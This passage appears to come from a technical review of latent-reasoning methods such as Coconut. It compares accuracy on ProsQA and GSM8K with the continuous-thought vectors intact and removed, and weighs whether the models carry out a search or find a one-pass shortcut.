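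| Experiment | Model | Vectors intact | Vectors removed or noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Aswal and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform* | Standard Coconut | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform* | Coconut with revised training | 93.6% | 4.4% |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | Two-layer model trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |

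The standard fine-tuned model evidently doesn't need its vectors for ProsQA. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues could read the final answer from the first position onwards and didn't see the model progress through the intermediate categories. They concluded that it finds the answer in one pass and then copies it to the later positions. But the model does use its vectors for some tasks. In Aswal's experiment, deleting them cut Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.7% to 7.7%.

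Patterns in the vectors that look like a search are weak evidence of one by themselves. Aswal and colleagues found the same apparent breadth-first pattern in a model with fixed pause tokens, which passes nothing from one step to the next. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that deeper nodes tend to gain support at later steps (correlation 0.833). But it also reports that once the right answer had taken the lead, later steps overturned results about as often as they corrected them (15.6% and 16.1%).

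Models can learn to depend on the vectors. In the revised training, the model predicted only the next step at each early stage, not the final answer, and it reused data from earlier stages. Neither change was enough alone. The model trained from scratch also relied on its vectors, which showed signs of holding several possible next steps at once. But the accuracies of 4.4% and 13.8% exaggerate the effect. A model that still chose between the two options would get about half right, so the disruption must often have stopped these models from naming either one.

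Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call the fine-tuned model's method a shortcut, but finding the answer in one pass doesn't rule out a search. GPT-2 has 12 layers, and Saparov's model searched 20 steps with six. Testing deeper graphs can help distinguish a shortcut from a search. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) trained five GPT-style models on an extended version of ProsQA. The three that answered directly, wrote a chain of thought or used pause tokens did well on familiar problems but relied on local features of the graph and generalized poorly. The other two, which passed activations from step to step, learned a forward search that widened the set of reachable nodes at each step, and could handle longer paths than those in training. So Hao and colleagues may have been right that such models can search, although their own results on ProsQA didn't show it.

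ProsQA's weakness is that its two options can differ in ways other than whether a path leads to them. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) uses a task in which both options have the same depth and number of links, so they differ only in whether they are connected to the starting node. A model that had to answer directly scored 49.0% on this task, no better than guessing, even though its training moved gradually from easy graphs to hard ones.
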